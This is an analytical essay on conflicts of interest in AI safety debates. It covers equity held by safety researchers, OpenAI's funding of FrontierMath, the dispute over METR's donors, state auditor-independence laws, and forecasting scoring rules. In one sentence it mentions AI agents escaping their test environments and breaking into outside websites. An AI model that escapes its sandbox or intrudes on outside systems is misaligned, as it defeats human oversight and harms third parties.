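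Staff still had to tell grant approvers about conflicts of interest. Under a later version of the rules, which Open Philanthropy has summarised, grant investigators keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors who might pose a conflict. Lawyers then decide what each conflict requires, from telling the approvers to bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. An approver who learns of a relationship can ask questions and change the decision, while a member of the public can only discount the explanation of the grant afterwards. Disclosure inside the organisation may therefore do more for the quality of grants than publication did, although outsiders now have to trust that the process works.

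### Three insiders and their shares

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who became president of Anthropic. He has declared this conflict often, told an interviewer that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" with the company, and said that he regularly opens meetings by mentioning it. When readers asked for details, he said that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity and none of her OpenAI equity to charity, and that the pledge was not legally binding. He did not say how much equity she had.

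One reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky answered that his wife had no immediate plan to give up all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, with or without equity. The last point is fair, but the equity still matters, because a couple with no shares would have much less to lose from a pause.

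Karnofsky also said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocates would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. If so, his warnings are statements against interest. A critic saw a danger in his work on safety standards, which companies would at first enforce on themselves. Companies can design self-regulation to look helpful and so avoid government regulation, and such standards would protect the equity's value. The declaration therefore gives readers reason to be more skeptical of some of Karnofsky's proposals but not others, and they have to work out which.

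The conflict seems to have affected the jobs he took more than the arguments he made. He said he might limit himself to advising on standards, and later said his new role would give him no authority over grants.

The commenter who challenged Carlsmith over his Anthropic equity argued that anyone who evaluates Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose a fortune if the evaluation finds that further training is unsafe. Someone else thought a person would have to be badly confused to put money ahead of human survival. The reply was that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are ambiguous.

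In his answer, Carlsmith separated two problems with employees holding equity. Equity might bias what they believe, for example about whether a safety test was reassuring. It might also give them a reason to act against their beliefs, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. Disclosure addresses only the first problem, because it helps readers discount what an employee says, and an employee who knows that a model is dangerous might say nothing.

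Most of Carlsmith's critics discussed his personal stake rather than his views on AI. He had invited this by writing a post about whether to take the job, which made his stake part of the argument.

Jacob Coxon faced similar questions in public. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years of research there and at OpenAI, he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to NDTV, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said at the time that he still held OpenAI equity. He has not said how much. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he hadn't given it up. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was blood money.

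Reich suggested that Coxon would have more moral credibility without the shares. Krabbe and Walton would call this a circumstantial attack, which targets conduct that doesn't fit a speaker's views, rather than a bias attack. A pause in AI development would probably make OpenAI's shares less valuable, so Coxon's warning went against his financial interest. On the earlier arithmetic, readers should give his warning about as much weight as the same warning from a former employee with no shares. Giving the money away might make Coxon more consistent, but it wouldn't change how dangerous AI is.

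He may also have non-financial interests, because the resignation made him famous. But he told the audience he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, and that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. Someone concerned only with his reputation as a whistleblower would have had good reason to keep quiet about those doubts.

### Who had the answers to the test

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of problems for comparing the mathematical ability of AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced it in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public in stages.

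| Date | What Epoch AI disclosed | What readers still didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing about OpenAI | OpenAI had paid for the benchmark |
| 20 December 2024 | A footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support" | OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions |
| January 2025 | OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, and would not get the solutions to 50 of them | How o3 would do on those 50 |

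The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the footnote appeared in the fifth update of Epoch's paper. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and got it shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI decided when readers would learn of its own interest. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

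The word "support" gave readers almost no idea what to check. The later statement was far more useful because the main worry was that OpenAI had seen the answers, rather than that Epoch's staff might favour OpenAI. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Some critics replied that a company could still benefit by testing many versions of a model and keeping whichever scored best.

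Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on 250 problems, and each version would solve 10% of such problems in the long run. By luck, the best version will score about 13.5%. Choosing a lucky version could not explain a jump from 2% to 25%, but a company that repeatedly adjusted its methods to raise its score on the same problems could gain much more. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the benchmark to guide o3's development.

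The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have would provide a rough check. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so the test could distinguish 25% from 2%, but not from 20%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, told readers he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running this test. He also said Epoch was still developing the set, after a colleague had given the impression that it already existed.

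In this case critics engaged mostly with the evidence. Once they knew who had the solutions, they could say what might have gone wrong and which test would detect it. They also complained that some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known, which a test could not resolve.

Epoch AI promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access from the outset. Its *Our Funding* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. About $48 million since June 2022 came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Readers can see how large this financial interest is, but they can't tell from the amount which way it might bias Epoch's work.

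### The evaluator and its donors

Coefficient Giving's money was also at the centre of a dispute about METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. In September 2026 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as an example. Within days Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter, alleged on X that METR couldn't be independent of Anthropic (Bass, 2026). He accused the company of building a machine for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public.

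According to the allegation, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, put his Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation pays for organisations that fund METR, as well as the Tarbell Center, which places AI reporters in newsrooms. The argument is that METR therefore needs Anthropic's shares to keep rising, so it can't be trusted to judge the company. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

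Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly 5 million views and said Protos had not evaluated whether it was true. Moskovitz confirmed the first step, saying that all of his and his wife's Anthropic shares were in their foundation and brought them no personal benefit. The amount is less certain. Bass put it at more than $7.7 billion, while Protos cites a *Forbes* estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of the company, or $7.7 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If Bass relied on that estimate, he treated its upper limit as a minimum. The foundation's latest tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, so outsiders can't determine the amount.

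The evidence for the second step is stronger for Tarbell than for METR. Tarbell says that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and that donors don't control its reporting. METR names many donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. However, the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool money from several sources. Open Philanthropy also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the research centre where METR began.

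Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. A commenter thought this missed the point, since Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president.

METR denies the payroll claim. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. The rule on employees is stricter than it used to be. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to such donations within limits and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

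Even if every link in Bass's chain exists, METR's financial incentive could be weak. Suppose that a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by 10%. A foundation with $7.7 billion of its shares would lose $770 million. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets a year, it would have about $38 million less to give annually. If METR indirectly received 2% of that giving, it would lose under $1 million a year, and it had recently raised $71 million in six months. A funder who stopped giving out of anger at the report would be a bigger threat, but that depends on the funder's character, not the share price.

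The direction of the alleged bias is also unclear. Bass argues that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic, which would make its reports too mild. He also argues that the same network profits from alarm about AI, which would make them too harsh. Either kind of report would fit his theory, so no finding by METR could count against it. In the post, Bass doesn't discuss whether any particular finding was wrong or say whether he has an interest of his own.

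In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a stronger case that relies much less on money. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Readers can check the second claim against the terms of the agreement, and it would hold even if METR had no donors.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges credits METR for its candour, but the disclosure didn't remove the ties.

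Critics have also accused Anthropic of saying too little about non-financial interests. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* is a forum post about the company's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. According to the post, Amodei was the 43rd person to sign a pledge run by a charity in the movement, and many early and senior employees consider themselves effective altruists. Readers might take this as evidence that the company's leaders sincerely worry about AI, that they share the assumptions of a close-knit group, or both.

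Newspapers have made similar complaints about journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that donors worried about AI pay the salaries of Tarbell's fellows, who then report on AI risk for major outlets. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the charge to other groups that warn about AI. It is clear which way the donors lean, but not how much they affect coverage. Reporters who already care about AI risk are more likely to apply, so the fellowship could tilt coverage without changing what any reporter thinks. Comparing the fellows' articles with those by other reporters at the same outlets would show the size of the tilt, but not which group's articles were more accurate.

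### People who play the danger down

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises President Trump, also questioned METR's ties to people and investors linked to Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Sacks is open to similar questions himself, because in 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some investments in those fields.

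A waiver goes further than a declaration because it permits an official to act despite a conflict, on the ground that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. The public learned that Sacks had investments in AI start-ups but could not reliably work out their value, so it had to trust a government lawyer's judgement that they were small enough. The investments probably bias him, if at all, towards playing the danger down, since strict rules or a slowdown would hurt many AI start-ups.

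Sacks calls people who want an AI slowdown the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The label suggests a possible motive for their arguments but doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Critics who answer him only by mentioning his investments make the same mistake, which C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. METR's social ties are equally real whether Sacks or Gyges mentions them.

Jensen Huang hardly needs to declare his interest, because everyone knows Nvidia sells AI chips. He told Trump that companies can choose for themselves how fast to go, and readers will assume that a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. But even an obvious interest may be more complicated than it seems. In an Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times republished, Harrison Rolfes, the investment analyst who accused AI companies of building a moat, said chipmakers could also gain if the biggest companies used safety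 to shut out smaller ones, because the biggest companies buy enormous amounts of computing power.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says he isn't worried about AI destroying humanity. He also runs an AI company, worth about $3 billion, that is pursuing an alternative to the language models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. His company gains at its rivals' expense if people believe that language models are a dead end, and the whole industry gains if they believe that AI in general is safe.

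The first of these beliefs is easier to test, since anyone can see what new language models can do. As for the second, LeCun dismissed the danger of extinction long before he founded the company, so his equity in it can't have created that opinion. But he was then a senior scientist at Meta, which had an interest of its own, so he wasn't speaking as a complete outsider then either.

Investors and executives have also paid for political campaigns. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, which was set up in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It is a super PAC, a type of American political committee that can spend without limit but must report its donors. Allied non-profits that run advertisements about issues usually don't have to name their donors. This exemption applies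 to both sides of the debate, and Anthropic has given money to a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Someone who sees an advertisement from such a group can't tell which company paid for it, or whether any did. They can only apply an average level of suspicion, which will be too low if a company paid and too high if worried citizens did. Unravelling, in which people infer from silence that a party has an interest to hide, doesn't help much because few viewers notice that a donor's name is missing. These campaigns can also choose any topic that sways voters, so their advertisements need not contain an argument about AI for critics to answer.

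### Do the companies' warnings serve the companies?

In autumn 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public, their leaders warned that AI might threaten humanity and asked for outside testing. Critics proposed several ways this could benefit the companies. Rolfes thought they wanted to reassure investors and block smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's centre for testing AI, observed that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that centre. At Stanford, Coxon suggested that companies also talk about slowing down to keep their employees from leaving.

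Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that the theories of this kind he had seen were "clearly false". He named three: that the companies are advertising their products' power, that they are distracting people from other harms, and that they are seeking regulatory capture. He offered three tests.

If people with nothing to sell are just as worried about AI as the companies are, the companies can't have invented the worry to sell their products. Alexander cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and now campaign about the danger, and a survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also listed people who had left AI companies to raise the alarm.

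The test depends on the experts being independent. Suppose a reader thinks that an expert is twice as likely to warn of a danger if it is real than if it is not. Warnings from two experts who reached their views separately multiply the odds that the danger is real by four, but if the second expert merely trusts the first, the odds only double. Some of Alexander's witnesses are close to the people whose sincerity is in question. Christiano, for example, lived with Karnofsky while working with Amodei on OpenAI's small safety team. Hinton had been at Google, so he was not an outsider until he resigned. A list of people who quit and gave warnings also leaves out those who quit without giving any.

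Alexander mentioned LeCun's $3 billion company in brackets, right after noting that Hinton and Bengio had no ties to a major AI company. This encourages readers to attribute LeCun's opinion to his financial interest, though he held it before he had the company.

Warnings about AI can be self-serving even when the danger is real. Alexander cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI, as an expert who gave up a great deal to speak out. Kokotajlo agrees with the AI companies about the danger but distrusts their response to it. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action.

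**Did the speakers raise the risk before they had a stake in AI?** Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, before he had an AI business. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. These dates are strong evidence that none of them got the belief from owning an AI company.

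An interest can still affect what people do with a belief they already held, including how often they mention it and which remedies they prefer. The interest can also predate the company. In the same 2015 post, Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Someone already thinking of starting an AI laboratory might expect to be among those it would speed up.

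A better version of this test would compare what leaders say when their company's interest changes but the evidence doesn't. That comparison isn't possible for autumn 2026. The warnings grew louder shortly before the companies planned to sell shares, as critics say, but also shortly after AI agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into outside websites, so either the planned sales or the break-ins could explain the timing.

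**Would the scheme pay?** Alexander argues that if the companies were plotting this way, the plot would be very stupid. Whether that is true depends on the warnings' likely effects. Suppose the industry is worth 100 and one company has 30% of it.

| Result of the warnings | Industry's value | Company's share | Company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Rules that burden smaller rivals more | 90 | 40% | 36 |
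| A long slowdown | 50 | 30% | 15 |

The company gains 6 from rules that favour it and loses 15 from a slowdown, so warnings benefit it only if favourable rules are more than two and a half times as likely as a slowdown. With these invented figures, a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone is taking a large gamble. The test therefore counts against an elaborate plan for regulatory capture, but less against smaller motives, such as impressing customers or keeping worried staff, which warnings can serve even if no law passes. Executives may also misjudge the odds, so a company could attempt regulatory capture even when it is a bad bet.

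Defenders of the companies' sincerity add that AI firms discourage employees from talking publicly about extinction. That would be strange if the firms wanted to spread fear as marketing, but they might discourage such talk simply to control their message.

Anthropic said through a spokesperson that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence than an essay, because it costs the company money even if nobody believes it. Conduct also provides evidence on the other side. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in November an outside group found Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. That might be hypocrisy, or Anthropic might believe that slowing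 down alone would only let its rivals overtake it.

Alexander's tests don't examine what the companies ask lawmakers to do, which is where regulatory capture would show. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, relays a claim that Anthropic tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the European Union, California and New York. If that claim is true, Anthropic was not seeking the strictest possible rules to crush smaller rivals, though it may have wanted rules that suited itself.

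A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 gives readers something more definite to judge, because they can compare it with the state laws it would have replaced without deciding whether Amodei is sincere. Zvi, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

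## Methods that change or test incentives instead of declaring them

Carlsmith and Karnofsky declared their interests in Anthropic, but readers still had to guess how far those interests affected their views. Readers have less to guess when a speaker gets rid of the interest, when a sponsor gives up control over what the speaker publishes, when speakers are rewarded for being right, or when people with opposed interests examine the same question.

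### Selling the shares or taking cash

Suppose an employee who owns $2 million of an AI company's shares has to report on a safety test. If an alarming report would cut the share price by 10%, writing it would cost the employee $200,000. If they had already sold the shares (divestment), or if the company had always paid them in cash, they would lose no money when the price fell, but they could still lose a promotion or a friend because of the report.

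Experiments support removing a conflict more clearly than declaring one. In the coin-jar study by Cain and colleagues, advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate added 86 cents to their own estimates, far less than conflicted advisers added, whether or not they disclosed the conflict. But the experimenters assigned the conflicts before anyone gave advice, so the unconflicted advisers had no earlier conflict in the study to influence them. Someone who sells shares after five years may keep opinions they formed as a shareholder.

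Selling shares also leaves other obligations in place. Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. But when she left OpenAI, she had signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. She later understood from lawyers that it was unlikely to be enforceable, but a more cautious person might have kept quiet.

Some people can divest more easily than others. Employees can't sell shares that haven't vested, and it can be hard to find a buyer for shares in a private company. Refusing equity is easier for someone with savings than for someone with debts and children, and a young company may have little cash to offer in place of equity. If the field insisted on divestment, it might lose some of the people who know AI companies best. Those who do sell may also unintentionally reinvest in AI. If AI companies make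 up a fifth of a stock market fund, someone who moves $2 million into it still has $400,000 invested in those companies.

### Whether evaluators should take payment

METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which sets out Apollo's policy, argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like more established ones and that evaluators deserve fair pay.

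Apollo has several rules to stop that money from affecting its findings. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. Staff with a financial interest in a company must recuse themselves from its evaluation.

Recusal is easier on people than divestment because they can keep their shares. But it only keeps one person's interest out of one evaluation, and it doesn't help if the whole organisation depends on the client. It can also remove the most knowledgeable person from the evaluation. Apollo's published rule mentions only financial interests, so it's unclear whether an evaluator would have to step aside if a close friend had built the model.

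A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence the evaluator, who may want to be hired again. Suppose a contract pays $1 million whatever the result, and the company renews it 90% of the time after a mild report but 60% after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an average of $300,000 in future fees.

Companies don't pay METR a fee that they could withhold, but METR relies on them for free access to their models. Donors could cover the cost of that access, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had received computing credits and some non-public access, but had no formal commitments that access would continue. A company that can end access at will can punish a harsh report by doing so.

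Depending on donors also creates incentives. An evaluator with 20 equal donors would lose only 5% of its income if one left over a report. But if half of them own shares in the same company or belong to the same social circle, ten might leave together. The allegations about METR's donors concerned this kind of shared interest. Donors who worry about AI could instead push an evaluator towards alarm. METR has some other income, including a small contract with the European AI Office.

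If METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose it in the affected assessment. Readers still have to take METR's account of its conflicts partly on trust, because its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). To help prevent leaks, staff sort such information into six levels, from public to internally restricted, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model METR is testing, which they refer to by a codename.

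Neither organisation has published a comparison showing that its policy makes evaluations more accurate. The closest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the legal limit when it wasn't, and the factories then polluted less.

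The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It does show that paid auditors can become much more honest if the company they inspect neither chooses nor pays them. AI companies could likewise pay into a shared fund and let someone else pick the evaluator. Rechecking the evaluator's work would be harder, because many judgements about AI risk, unlike pollution readings, have no right answer.

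### Independence rules in Illinois and California

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the company has met the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, including that it follow its own published safety framework.

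California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet state law. A second California law, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), lets the state designate expert evaluators as "independent verification organizations". The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework, and no company has to hire one of these organisations.

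| | Illinois | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | The evaluator must identify and manage them |
| Fee | Allowed, but not tied to the result | Reasonable fee allowed | Market rate allowed, but not tied to the result |
| Former employees of the company | No specific ban, but the report must list auditors' conflicts | Can't audit work they had a significant role in during the past 12 months | No specific rule |
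| Job offers from the company | No specific ban | No seeking, negotiating or accepting during the audit | No specific rule |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Banned | No specific rule |
| Publication | The company publishes the report, with redactions | The company receives the report | The evaluator reports yearly on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence |

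All three laws let the company choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Illinois has the strictest rule on financial ties, but its list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest". Lawyers may have to settle whether the term covers free model access or a donor who owns shares in the company.

California's legislators weakened some of their rules before passing them. Earlier drafts of AB 1405, reproduced by CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets an auditor start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of SB 813 required evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company they assess. The final version drops "financial", according to CalMatters. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from one company might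 therefore qualify, if the state accepts its safeguards.

NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that there were no recognised standards for auditing the safety of frontier models and no certified auditors. The group has an interest in avoiding regulation, but readers can check its claim. Illinois audits begin in 2028, but California may not open its register of auditors until 2029, which makes the problem worse. Registration won't prove that an auditor is competent, and strict independence rules could shrink an already small pool of experts.

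The Illinois Act also penalizes companies that build the largest models if they make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from those models. The rule covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. It doesn't apply to commentators, charities or evaluators. Penalties helped to reduce bias in Church and Kuang's experiment, but there an investor who asked for a penalty was certain to get one. A regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company's estimate of a future danger was misleading.

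### Giving up control over publication

A sponsor can promise in writing not to change or block what a researcher publishes. This works best if the sponsor signs before anyone knows the results. A sponsor that decides afterwards can release favorable results and withhold the rest, so readers learn little from its permission to publish.

In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, a signed waiver made economists more trusting. The evidence that waivers make published claims more accurate is indirect. Oostrom found that sponsored drug trials looked better largely because less favorable trials were missing, and a waiver would let researchers publish those trials themselves. However, researchers who want more funding might still choose not to.

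Companies have usually kept some control over AI evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. According to a summary of the project, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. METR probably couldn't have seen that evidence without this arrangement, but readers can't tell how representative the approved evidence is unless METR describes what it left out.

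Illinois similarly lets companies remove passages from the auditor's report, which they publish themselves, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They can also redact the copy that the state's Attorney General requests. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, unless the description would cause the same harm. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to list any important gaps in the evidence or in their access, but only the company is sure to see that list.

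A complete waiver is unrealistic when a report might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. An agreement could let the company remove dangerous details but leave the conclusion to the evaluator, who could state whether the missing details would change a reader's view of the risk. The agreement would also need to let the evaluator reveal that a company had refused access. Otherwise the company could block an unwelcome test without the public knowing, and the evaluator would have no results to publish.

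### Scoring forecasts

People who forecast events can be rewarded for accuracy through a proper scoring rule, which gives them their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. For a single event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the chance of some AI accident is 30% can expect these scores:

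Says 30%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

Says 10%: 0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference instead of its square, the forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying zero, so denying the risk altogether would give the better expected score.

The Brier score punishes small distortions very lightly. If *q* is what the forecaster believes and *r* is what they report, the expected score is

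*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

Shading a forecast by 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, but shading it by 5 points adds only 0.0025. A forecaster who pays $1,000 times their score would lose an extra $40 on average in the first case and $2.50 in the second. Someone with shares or a consulting contract at stake may be happy to pay that.

Reputation can also work against honest forecasts. In research published in 2006, the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled forecasters who want to look well informed. A forecaster whose private evidence points away from the common view has a reason to stay near it anyway, because a surprising forecast that fails will make them look incompetent. In a contest that only the best forecaster wins, contestants instead exaggerate their differences from the crowd. If most people say 10%, a contestant who repeats that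 number can at best share the win. Someone who sees more danger than most people do might therefore understate it to protect a career but overstate it to win a prize.

The problem is worse when the advice affects whether anyone learns the truth. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of an adviser who tells an investor not to fund a start-up. If nobody funds it, the investor never learns whether the advice was good. The same could happen when an AI evaluator recommends against releasing a model.

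Suppose good evaluators judge correctly 90% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time. The two kinds are equally common, and nobody, including the evaluators, knows which kind any evaluator is. The public thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model is safe. An evaluator's test indicates that the model is safe, which raises the evaluator's own estimate to 67%.

| What the evaluator says | What the public learns | Expected chance the public gives that the evaluator is good |
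|---|---|---|
| Safe | The company releases the model and everyone sees what happens | 47% |
| Unsafe | The company withholds the model and nobody finds out | 53% |
| Unsafe | A later test reveals the truth anyway | 33% |

If the public expects honest advice, an evaluator who thinks the model is probably safe protects their reputation by calling it unsafe, because they benefit from agreeing with the public and from preventing a test of their judgement. If there will be a later test, honesty becomes the better choice. Camara and Dupuis suggest that competing experts and other sources of information can reduce this distortion. They also find that a better reputation can make an expert less credible, because a more trusting audience is more likely to follow advice that prevents a test. Their argument is theoretical, so it can't show how often real evaluators behave this way.

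### Forecasters' records on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier contests). By 2025, many of the short-term questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI.

Three of the AI questions asked how well models would score on standard tests, and a fourth asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, experts gave the outcomes that occurred a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The Olympiad forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

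Readers who discounted the experts' forecasts because excitement about AI benefits the experts' careers would have moved further from the truth on these questions. This is only weak support for trusting experts more in general, because all four questions depended on how fast AI improved, and a single surprise could have thrown off every forecast. The Institute also found no clear link between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was, so a good record of forecasting test scores doesn't settle whose estimate of extinction to believe.

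### Bets and prediction markets

A bet makes someone pay for being wrong, which may discourage claims they don't believe. But it is weak evidence of what they believe if the stake is small compared with their other interests. An executive with $50 million in shares could lose a $1,000 bet every week and still profit from reassuring investors. People may also bet against what they expect as insurance. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might bet on rapid progress, even if they think it unlikely, because they would win when they needed the money.

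In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading contracts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a new model this month, and its price is 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. Traders don't have to declare their interests for this to work, because anyone who sees that a price is biased can profit by correcting it. But if few people trade, a company or campaigner with enough money may be able to hold a price where they want it.

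Employees of the company might know the release date. An employee who buys at 40 cents makes 60 cents on each contract once the company releases the model, and the purchases make the price more accurate before the public hears anything. But the people who sell to the employee lose money, and they will stop trading if they expect to keep losing to insiders. The employee may also be breaking a promise of confidentiality.

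Insiders can also influence some of the events they bet on. An engineer with 50,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a model fails a safety test would gain $50,000 from a failure, minus the price of the contracts. The market would then have created a conflict of interest that other people might not know about if the engineer traded anonymously.

Neither scoring nor betting can reward accuracy about human extinction, because nobody would be around to give out scores or pay out bets if it happened. The Brier score is meant to make 20% the best answer for a forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of extinction. But the forecaster only receives a score if humanity survives, and so does best by saying zero.

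Market prices fail to measure extinction risk for the same reason. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, even if extinction is likely. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2050 pays in every future where anyone can spend the dollar, so its price would mostly reflect how much people dislike waiting for their money.

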